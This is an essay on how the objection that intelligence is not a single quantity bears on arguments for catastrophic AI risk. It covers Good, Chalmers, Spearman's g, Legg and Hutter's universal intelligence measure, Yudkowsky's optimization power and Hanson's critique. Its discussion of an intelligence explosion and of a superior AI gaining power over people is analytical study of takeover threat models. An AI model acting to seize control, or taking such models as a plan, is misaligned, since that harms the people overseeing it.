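# How the objection that intelligence is not one thing has shaped arguments about AI risk

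## The argument from greater intelligence and the objection to it

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic often start from the claim that machines will one day be more intelligent than people. Psychologists, cognitive scientists, philosophers and some AI researchers have answered by rejecting unitary intelligence, the view that intelligence is a single quantity or faculty by which every mind can be ranked. They argue that "more intelligent than humans" either means nothing or combines several claims that need separate evidence.

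A well-known argument that AI is dangerous fails if the phrase "greater intelligence" has no meaning. But if the argument still holds when reworded without the phrase, the objection is mostly about vocabulary. Which is right depends on the step that uses the word "intelligence".

### Good's argument and its three premises

The classic version of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

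The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the reasoning in *The Singularity*. He argued that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers concluded that the sequence leads to superintelligence, which he defined as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Most later writers use the word for a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive domains. Chalmers acknowledged that this reasoning takes two things for granted: that intelligence exists, and that we can compare how much of it different systems have.

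The case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in three premises. The comparison premise is that an AI could be more intelligent than humans. The growth premise is that more intelligence makes it easier to produce still more intelligence. The advantage premise is that greater intelligence gives power over those who have less.

The advantage premise is easy to miss in Good's paper. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, but added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* prints this condition in full. Chalmers's quotation stops just before it, as does the one in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), a recent philosophical attack on the idea of a single scale. The condition implies danger, because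 it makes sense only if people could not be sure of controlling such a machine without its help. Good had been blunter six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later began from Good's 1965 proposal and made the risk of catastrophe its main subject.

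### The general factor and its critics

Much of the objection draws on a century-old dispute in psychology. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, reported how closely schoolchildren's performance in one subject matched their performance in others. He measured this by correlation, a number from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. At a boys' preparatory school he compared places in Classics, French, English and mathematics with musical talent and with the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. Every pair correlated positively. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, English and mathematics at 0.64. Musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) and mathematics (0.51) than with the ability to tell tones apart (0.40). The samples were tiny by later standards; Spearman's chief correlation at this school came from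 22 boys.

Spearman then tried to correct for measurement error, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. His correction divides the correlation between two groups of measurements by the square root of the product of the correlations within each group. To check it, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. The corrected correlation, 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), is about 1, which is right because both had aimed at the same bands. When he applied the correction to his pupils' results, the element common to the school subjects and the element common to the sensory tests also correlated at about 1. He took this as evidence that intellectual activities all draw on something they share, though in different proportions. He estimated the ratio of the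 shared part to the specific part at 99 to 1 in Classics, 49 to 51 in music, and 19 to 81 in telling weights apart.

Psychologists now call the shared element the general factor, or g, a statistical summary of the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Spearman was more careful about its nature than his reputation suggests. He wrote of a common "Function (or group of Functions)" and left what it was to later work.

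In *The Vectors of Mind*, the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone (1934) accepted that all mental tests correlate positively, but disputed Spearman's view that a single general factor, g, explains why. He said that such correlations can always be described so that one factor stands out, but that this factor changes with the tests. If a psychologist assembles several batteries of tests, each with a single common factor, and then makes a new battery from a few tests of each, one factor will no longer account for the correlations. Thurstone thought the choice of which original factor to call g was statistically arbitrary, much as a physicist may describe a movement by one force or by three, whichever is convenient. He reanalysed twenty tests that another psychologist had used to support Spearman, and found that they needed two factors and fell into two clusters, one verbal and one perceptual.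 According to New World Encyclopedia's *L. L. Thurstone*, his own theory centred on several "Primary Mental Abilities".

Later rival theories moved further from g. Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* (1983) introduced the theory of multiple intelligences. In Chilson and Schwitzgebel's summary, Gardner held that evolution and the nervous system prepare people for particular intellectual operations and leave them poor at others, so the all-purpose thinking machine of older psychology does not exist. Robert Sternberg separated practical intelligence from the analytic, academic kind, and a chart of theories on Skepticality includes this division. The same chart lists the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's verdict on g as "Reified Abstraction". Gould's charge, best known from *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), was that psychologists had calculated a summary of test scores and then talked as if they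 had found an object in the head. The dispute was also political. Gould's *Curveball* (1994) reviewed *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and class in American life.

Psychologists kept g despite all this. The abstract of *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004), a survey in a leading journal a hundred years after Spearman, reports wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top and more specific abilities below. So critics of AI risk are wrong if they say that psychologists have abandoned general intelligence. But g describes differences between people, which is a problem for defenders who appeal to it.

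Among the cars on sale in a country, engine power, brakes and sound insulation probably correlate, because more expensive cars tend to be better in all three respects. A statistician could extract a general car factor from the figures, though no single part of a car corresponds to it. Every car also needs wheels, but wheels add nothing to the correlations, because cars do not differ in whether they have them. Minds may be similar in both ways. A strong g could arise without any single mechanism behind it, and a mechanism that all healthy people share in nearly the same form would hardly show up in g at all.

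Spearman half saw this. Two men's fortunes will correlate if both hold shares in the same stock, he remarked, whereas the weather may correlate with sunspots through some more complicated interaction of forces; he thought the distinction superficial. It is not superficial for anyone who wants to know how a mind works. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, put the modern version of the point: factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible, but many other causal arrangements would produce the same pattern. (Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson had already proposed one, in which each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small processes.)

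People who write about AI usually use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn and act well across many domains, rather than g. Humans have much more of this ability than mice do, regardless of how people's test scores correlate. Evidence for or against g therefore doesn't settle whether general intelligence in this sense exists or whether a machine could have it. A high IQ score is also weaker evidence about a language model's abilities than about a person's. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, IQ tests at best track a wider set of abilities in humans, and the same link can't be assumed in a different kind of system.

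### When one mind outranks another

Whether minds have an order at all is partly a matter of arithmetic. Here are three imaginary minds with scores out of ten.

| | Mathematics | Persuasion | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Mind B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mind C | 10 | 3 | 7 |

A beats B on every ability listed, so we can call A the abler mind without a theory of intelligence, and A will have the higher total under any set of positive weights. A and C have no order until someone chooses weights, because C leads in mathematics and planning while A leads in persuasion. A wins by 21 to 20 if the scores are simply added, but C wins by 30 to 29 if mathematics counts twice. Mathematicians call an arrangement like this, in which some pairs have a rank and others don't, a partial ordering.

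As more abilities are compared, it soon becomes normal for neither of two minds to be better at all of them. If scores on different abilities were independent, one mind would beat the other on all three of three abilities in a quarter of pairs, and on all ten of ten abilities in one pair out of 512. Positive correlations raise these odds, so g makes ranking people somewhat less arbitrary. Nothing guarantees similar correlations when one of the minds is a machine, which may be superb at one thing and hopeless at another.

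Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence varies along an enormous number of dimensions and that any scale meant to replace them would be arbitrary. To get a single score, they write, one would have to divide cognition into types of task, weight the types, measure performance on each and combine the results. One way of doing this might give a system a score of 3.56, but there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different score.

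Even without a perfect scale, some comparisons of intelligence are more than a matter of taste. B is one point better than C at persuasion, so strictly speaking neither ranks above the other. But B comes out ahead only if the weight on persuasion is greater than the sum of five times the weight on mathematics and four times the weight on planning. Nearly every weighting that anyone would defend puts C first. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for cases like this when they grant that a chess program is narrower than a human by almost any plausible measure.

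Good's definition does not need a single scale of intelligence. His machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, so it outranks them however those activities are weighted. This is a very demanding claim, because one lasting weakness in the machine would make it false. His next step requires much less, since it depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. He speaks as if intelligence were a single quantity in which people and machines compete only when he writes that "the intelligence of man" would be left far behind.

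### Four forms of the objection

People who say that intelligence is not one thing may mean any of four things, and some switch between these meanings without saying so.

Critics who say intelligence is not one thing may mean that there is no single scale. This counts mainly against the comparison premise, but it also weakens the growth premise because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, the vertical axis on a graph of intelligence over time has to represent something that can be ordered. A defender can instead list separate abilities and argue that machines will surpass people in all of them, or in those that matter for control. The defender then has to say which abilities those are and why we should expect machines to lead in all of them together.

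Others would accept a rough ranking but deny that there is a general faculty, a single capacity whose improvement raises performance at every task. They mainly object to the growth premise. If skill at AI design has little to do with skill at persuasion or at running a factory, a system might get steadily better at designing its successors while those successors remained poor at everything else. Good's loop could still continue, because it only requires each system to design a better designer, but the defender would have no assurance that it produces minds that are better in every area.

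A third complaint is that intelligence is not what gives power. This challenges only the advantage premise, since a person could believe in a perfect scale of intelligence and still doubt that whoever is at the top of it rules the rest. Power also takes money, allies, equipment, legal authority and time. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the scale, but they give an example that also illustrates this complaint. They note that a language model on a server in the desert can do nothing without electricity, and neither can a human being in interstellar space. The natural reply is that people got their money, allies and equipment largely by thinking. The strength of that reply depends on how much they gained by thinking and how much came from numbers, inheritance and luck.

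Finally, the critic may say that the word "intelligence" carries social values that are mistaken for measurement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Deciding which behaviour counts as intelligent partly means deciding which behaviour is desirable, and critics of testing add that such decisions have worked against disabled people and racial minorities. In the table above, the values enter through the choice of columns and weights, so the comparison premise is the most exposed to this objection. The advantage premise may also seem more plausible than it should, because "intelligent" is a word of praise and it sounds natural that the more intelligent should come out on top. Still, statements that use a value-laden word can be true. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list health as another thick concept,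 and doctors can find out whether a drug cures an infection.

### What counts as influence

The evidence for whether any of these objections changed the case for AI risk is what people wrote and when. The best documentary evidence of influence is an author citing the objection and changing a definition or a premise. If an author makes the same change without citing the objection, the critics may have prompted it or the author may have had other reasons, and without a letter or an acknowledgement it is unclear which. Some authors do not answer the objection. Others answer it and change nothing, and they may be right to if it does not address the premise they rely on.

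Chalmers states that his argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared. He then grants that "someone" might deny this, but names nobody at that point. This shows that he was aware of the objection by 2010, but not which critic, if any, he got it from.

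## 2005–2013: Intelligence redefined as the power to achieve goals

In 2005, five years before Chalmers published his argument, the AI theorists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave a short account of what it would mean for one system to be more intelligent than another at a conference in Edinburgh. The full version, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter 2007), collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

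Legg and Hutter surveyed the dispute over whether intelligence is one ability or many, from Thurstone's seven primary abilities and J. P. Guilford's 120 categories to Spearman's g, and cited Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*. They took no side because their definition did not depend on the answer. A statement signed by 52 experts had described intelligence as a capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter answered that intelligence is the "effect" of capacities like these, and that a machine might achieve the same effect with capacities that people lack. They also saw a similarity between their own view and a definition that begins by denying that intelligence is "a single, unitary ability".

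So they stopped relying on a general faculty but kept the single scale. One merit they claimed for their measure was that it gives every agent one number, so anyone can compare any two agents directly.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter treated every test of intelligence as a game in which an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. A cleverer agent keeps track of the results and changes its guess if the coins are biased.

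An agent's universal intelligence is its total score over all such games, with some games counting for more than others:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. E contains every environment whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

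An environment's weight depends on K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of less than a millionth.

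Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter also wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

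They then ranked some simple agents. One that acts at random ranks near the bottom. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded does better, one that remembers two turns instead of one does better still, and one that plans ahead ranks above all three. Planning helps in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times the reward for resting. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run, ranks highest. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

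Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, ranks below the agent with the table because it can only play chess, and chess carries little weight in the score because its rules take a long program to specify. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. The human brain is specialised for the information that human senses provide, and they wondered whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms of the time. If a person would not, the measure is a poor guide to the danger Good had in mind, since no program in 2007 was close to taking control of anything. Nobody can calculate the answer, because no computer can work out K in general.

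### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

Suppose only two games existed, with shortest descriptions of one bit and two bits. Their weights would be 1/2 and 1/4. On another reference machine the two lengths might be reversed, which would swap the weights.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
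| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.575 |

A is the more intelligent agent on the first machine and B on the second, although neither has changed in any way.

Legg and Hutter anticipated this. Early in their paper they called the weighting of different areas of performance a fundamental problem for any intelligence test, and they later conceded that "the relative intelligence of agents can change" with the reference machine. They took reassurance from a theorem that any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a translating program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest descriptions by at most the length of that program. But if that program is 20 bits long, a weight can still change by a factor of about a million. They expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as everyone used simple machines, and in the same list of the measure's merits they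 wrote that it depends on no subjective criteria.

The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method beats any other when all possible problems count equally, and one critic had concluded from it that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they do not count all environments equally. They were right, but it follows that their measure could not rank agents at all if it did not give simple environments more weight.

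Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of machine can reverse the ranking. Their argument works for any policy that a computer could follow, however stupid, such as always pressing the left button. For that policy, they use an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps pressing left but gives no further reward once it presses anything else. Some universal machine gives this environment about 99 per cent of the total weight. An agent that uses those weights expects a reward of at most 0.0099 from pressing another button, so it will press left for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It therefore never discovers that pressing another button would not have ended its rewards.

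AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, behaves this way too if it starts from those weights. Leike and Hutter called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective" because, depending on the choice of machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum and any computable policy can score close to the maximum.

They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because if two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards what the first one does and punishes what the second one does. In the table of imaginary minds, mind A outranked mind B without weights, but no agent can outrank another that way across all computable environments. To say that one is more intelligent, we have to weight the environments or leave some of them out.

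A defender can fairly reply that the machines in these proofs are contrived. Leike and Hutter themselves called one of theirs unnatural. But the reply needs a test of naturalness, and in 2015 they saw no prospect of one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a partial test. If some classes of machine are especially good for learning from data, those classes can't allow arbitrary weights. This rules out some classes but doesn't pick one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes another approach, in which Sunehag and Hutter started from one machine and looked for better ones, on which programs of high utility would be short. An engineer might well want such a machine, but someone has to decide what is useful, and that decision determines the weights.

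Other writers object to favouring simplicity at all. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the ones that take 100 or fewer determine nearly the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents by their decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each with its own difficulty weight. Its users have to choose the tasks and the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say the same of every attempt at a single score.

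None of this has led Legg and Hutter to drop the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report they co-wrote, still describes a "continuum of machine intelligence" that ends in a theoretically well understood "Universal AI". But it describes superintelligence as exceeding what groups of humans can do across a very broad spectrum of tasks. That description is about a range of abilities and doesn't depend on the formula.

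### Optimization power and efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a similar idea from a different starting point. He wanted to describe powerful machines without assuming that they would resemble people. In 2008 he proposed measuring a system by its optimization power, meaning how small a set of preferred outcomes it can reliably achieve out of all possible outcomes.

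Calculating optimization power requires a ranking of outcomes by the system's own preferences and some way of counting them. Suppose there are 2^20 possible outcomes, a little over a million, and the system reliably achieves one of the 2^5, or 32, that it ranks highest. Those 32 make up one in 32,768 (2^15) of the possible outcomes, so the system's optimization power is 15 bits. Each additional bit halves that fraction.

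On this account, doing well in one field is not enough to make a system intelligent. Yudkowsky observed that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither does the other's work, whereas a person can learn to do both by watching. A senior AI researcher had once suggested to him that memory and processing power might measure a machine's intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that a system should instead be rated lower if it needed more of these resources to get the same result. He therefore divided optimization power by the resources used, and called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization".

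Legg and Hutter had already rejected adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence, which they considered "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, gave Yudkowsky's side of the argument in a 2013 post, *What is Intelligence?* He wrote that if two agents can shape the world equally well but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be acting more intelligently.

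Both intuitions are sound, but the argument for catastrophe fits Legg and Hutter's better. A wasteful machine with a huge data centre could be more dangerous than an efficient one on a laptop, even though dividing by resources would rank it lower. Yudkowsky said that anyone interested in raw impact should speak of optimization power directly. Efficiency matters more to the growth premise, because it limits how much a system can achieve with the computers it already has.

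The division also creates a technical problem. A system that guesses at random needs about 32,768 tries to hit a 15-bit target and about a billion to hit a 30-bit one. Its score in bits doubles while the number of tries grows more than thirty-thousand-fold, so even this simple system has no fixed efficiency. We would have to agree on a resource limit or a task before comparing it with anything else.

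Comparing systems across fields is even harder. If one system scores more bits in engineering and another scores more in persuasion, their ranking depends on the weights we choose, as it did for minds A and C. The number of bits also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. The system that reached one of its best 32 outcomes out of 2^20 scored 15 bits. If we divide every other outcome into 1,024 slightly different versions, its score rises to almost exactly 25 bits, though its abilities have not changed.

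Muehlhauser acknowledged that the definition was vague. In a footnote he suggested fixing a standard set of preferences and environments and weighting them by "our concerns", since people care more about whether an AI can do science than whether it can paint abstract art, and more about what it can achieve in the solar system than inside a black hole. This is sensible, and it also avoids the problem posed by the theorem that no agent beats another in all possible worlds, because it leaves most of those worlds out. But it makes the definition depend on human interests, when the definition was meant to free intelligence from human standards.

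### What Greenfield had argued

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had already adopted Yudkowsky's definition in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They wrote that it would help them avoid common objections to the use of human-centred notions of intelligence, and they cited the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield for those objections. This is the clearest documented link in these years between a critic and a definition of intelligence in the literature on AI risk.

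In a commentary on Chalmers, Greenfield offered "reality checks" from neuroscience. Awret (2012), the guest editor of the journal issue that carried it, summarised her case in *Introduction*. Greenfield denied that the brain is a computing machine and that people will be able to emulate it. She granted that replacing neurons one at a time makes sense as a thought experiment, but considered it meaningless in practice. She also thought consciousness was crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom".

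A reader could agree with all of this and still believe in a single general intelligence that only conscious brains possess. The complaint about human-centred measures came from another commentator in the same issue, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who would have been the better citation. According to Chalmers's reply to the commentaries, Dennett thought that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure.

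The new definition deals with Greenfield's objection in a way. It identifies intelligence with performance, so a machine need not be conscious to count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter had given the same answer to John Searle, the philosopher who argued that a system could appear to understand Chinese without understanding a word. They said that understanding either affects what a system can do, in which case their measure will register it, or has no practical importance. Greenfield's view then becomes a prediction that machines without consciousness will do badly at whatever requires understanding. AI results in mathematics have not borne this out, though the prediction is harder to test for values and wisdom. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them written in a form that a computer can check.

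Chalmers answered Greenfield without redefining intelligence. He suggested that the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence", because an emulated brain would have human-level understanding, and a system with more understanding could create systems with even more. He let the critic choose the quantity, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon chose one to which Greenfield's objection would not apply.

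Her influence was therefore small. Yudkowsky had published the definition four years before her commentary appeared, so she cannot have prompted it, but she gave two later writers a reason to adopt it. AI researchers may have had more effect on vocabulary. According to MIRI's post, Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American association for AI, did not accept "human-level intelligence" as a meaningful notion, and Alan Bundy considered the concept not "well formed". Muehlhauser wrote that he had almost stopped using the phrase "human-level AI" because many people in the field reacted badly to it, though they did not object to the contrast between narrow and general intelligence. He kept his argument despite changing the term. He pointed out that nobody had needed an exact definition of a self-driving car to make progress on one, so nobody should wait for an exact definition of artificial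 general intelligence before discussing it. The comparison is fair about timing, but no one argued that a self-driving car would build a better self-driving car. Anyone whose argument relies on such a loop has to specify what is increasing.

### Hanson's objection to the explosion

The economist Robin Hanson attacked this point. According to Awret, he accepted all three steps of Chalmers's argument, from human-level AI to systems far beyond it. But he thought the quantity to watch was what people and machines achieve together, rather than the intelligence of any one system.

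Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in a long online debate in 2008. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would make his team better at building tools. By the logic of an intelligence explosion, his team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. The tools were good, and many of the ideas were eventually adopted elsewhere, but the team never came close to dominating the world. Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern, with thousands of improvements made in many places and spread by trade and imitation. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not improved the designers' brains, which were the most important part of the process, whereas an AI that rewrote its own thinking would improve that part too.

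In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson parodied the idea of an intelligence explosion. In his story, someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including the theory itself. After a few rounds, they are so much better at business, politics and war that they can take over the world. The story sounds silly because nobody believes such a theory exists. Hanson argued that the story of an intelligence explosion has the same form, and that "intelligence" just names average ability across many mental tasks. He found it plausible that machines would one day be better than people at nearly all of them, but he doubted that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go from weakness to world domination within weeks.

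Defining intelligence as being good at many things does not show that a single underlying ability explains them all and can be used to improve itself. A decathlete's total score rises when she improves at any event, but a high score doesn't help her throw the discus. Her general fitness might help, but whether minds have anything comparable is a factual question that a definition can't settle.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves their measure open to the objection that intelligence is not one thing. They avoided the dispute over faculties by defining intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and they measure it as a weighted total of the agent's performances across environments. But the growth premise depends on intelligence being a cause, something inside the machine that improves its design work and that the design work improves in turn. AI design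 would also add almost nothing to the total. If the environment in which an agent designs AI systems takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is about 1 in 10^301, so a machine could become the best AI designer in history without any noticeable change in its universal intelligence.

The ability to learn is a better candidate for the cause. People of much the same biological make-up have mastered farming, law and spaceflight, so whatever lets them learn one new field evidently helps with others. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that something general exists and can be improved. Hanson could reply that no individual mastered all those fields from scratch, and that most of what people can do came from other people. Both observations are true, but they leave open how much of human success a machine could reproduce alone, and how quickly.

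### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the growth premise in a long paper on what he called intelligence explosion microeconomics. He now asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a project gains by using its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms.

The arithmetic shows why this is better. Suppose each unit of improvement makes r further units possible. If r is 0.5, the first unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2. If r is 0.9, the total is 10. But if r is 1.1, each round adds more than the last, and the fiftieth further round alone adds about 117 units. Real returns would change as the work went on, but the example shows that "more intelligence produces more intelligence" can be true without each improvement helping enough to keep the process going.

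Some of Chalmers's critics, including the AI researchers Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott, had already raised the second of these. Aleksander, in Awret's summary, thought that increases in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. McDermott pointed out that a series of gains, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had required every step to be at least a certain size. This answers McDermott's mathematical point, but Chalmers still has to show that steps of that size would continue.

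Yudkowsky did not claim to know the rate of return. He discussed the evolution of the human brain, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs as evidence about it, and proposed that each side write down its assumed curves and say which ones are inconsistent with the historical record. This is a better basis for argument than the word "intelligence", because a critic can dispute a rate of return without first settling what intelligence is.

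Yudkowsky's paper discusses his disagreement with Hanson, including whether growth would happen in one project or across many. But he had been arguing about return curves since their 2008 debate, so the paper looks more like a development of his own case than a concession to Hanson. Hanson used his printed comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter to discuss the values of humanity's descendants, and did not repeat the objection.

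Part of the objection still applies after this change, because "cognitive" output covers many kinds of work and the returns may differ greatly between them. A machine that is excellent at improving algorithms gains less if its next step depends on a new chip factory. Who receives the returns also matters. If they spread through the whole economy, growth could speed up enormously without any single system pulling ahead.

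Genewein and colleagues frame the question of how large the returns are much as Yudkowsky did, and say that nobody can answer it definitively yet. If diminishing returns mean that each new step in capability takes exponentially more computing power, progress will be slow even while computing power grows exponentially. If capabilities grow in proportion to computing power, they will grow exponentially too, and AI systems that speed up AI research could make them grow faster still. Genewein and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that this faster growth would be sustained. They describe the endpoint of intelligence as theoretically well understood, but they can't derive from that theory how fast any system would approach it.

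### The cost of defining intelligence as getting one's way

The redefinition helped the comparison premise most. Once a defender explains that "more intelligent than humans" means doing better than people in a stated range of situations, a critic can no longer say the phrase has no meaning. The defender does not need a general factor or any resemblance to a human mind. If the machine does better in every situation, the defender does not need to weight the situations either. If the results are mixed, the defender does need weights, and the honest approach is Muehlhauser's, which is to choose them for a stated purpose. For the argument about catastrophe, the purpose is to find out who would control events on Earth.

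If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, the advantage premise, that the more intelligent side tends to get its way, is nearly true by definition. The argument then depends on the comparison premise, that a machine is more intelligent than people. Establishing this requires showing both that the machine reasons better and that it can get money, allies and equipment when it needs them, since people who have these achieve goals that others can't. The argument from intelligence to power thus becomes a single, larger claim that needs its own evidence.

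Yudkowsky did offer an argument for the connection, based on breadth. A tiger can kill a naked person in a pit, but it can't cope with a tank or poisoned meat, which nothing in its nature prepares it for. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to Deep Blue, could have won by pushing the computer off the table. In each case the opponent with the wider range of abilities makes a move that the narrower one can't understand or resist. This is a good reason to expect that a machine with a wider range than ours would be hard to control. But the tank came from an economy of millions of people, not from the person facing the tiger, and Yudkowsky conceded that when two intelligences of the same level compete, the one with more resources usually wins. When an AI first appeared, it would be in the tiger's position, facing a whole civilisation with its tools, unless it could get control of the tools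 too.

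## 2010–2014: Chalmers and Bostrom name specific abilities instead

Legg, Hutter and Yudkowsky had answered the objection by defining intelligence. In 2010, Chalmers instead set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as if intelligence were one measurable thing, and then asked how much of the argument would still hold if intelligence were not.

### Where Chalmers's argument needs a scale

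Chalmers argued from three premises: people will create AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human (AI+) will follow soon afterwards, and AI+ will soon lead to superintelligence (AI++). He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. All three premises assume there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

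The first premise hardly depends on a single scale of intelligence. Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it, or simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulated person would match the original at mathematics, persuasion and everything else, so it would be at human level no matter how anyone weighted those abilities. He also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it faster.

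The second premise depends on how people make that AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at sex does not produce genius babies. Neither is brain emulation, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. He expected learning algorithms and artificial evolution to be extendible. The objection starts to matter here, because a better learning algorithm may improve some abilities and not others.

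For the third premise, Chalmers supposed that the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, δ, and that each system can build another that exceeds it by at least δ. This argument relies on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one.

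This step requires a measure of how far apart minds are, not just a ranking, because δ is a distance. Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of the same measure. Suppose successive systems score 100, 200, 300 and 400. The steps between them are equal, but if we take logarithms of the scores, the steps shrink from 0.30 to 0.18 to 0.12. Chalmers responded by allowing only measures that fit our intuitions about how much more intelligent one system is than another. We have such intuitions about people and mice, but it is hard to see where we would get them for two machines that are both far more intelligent than we are.

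### An explosion without intelligence

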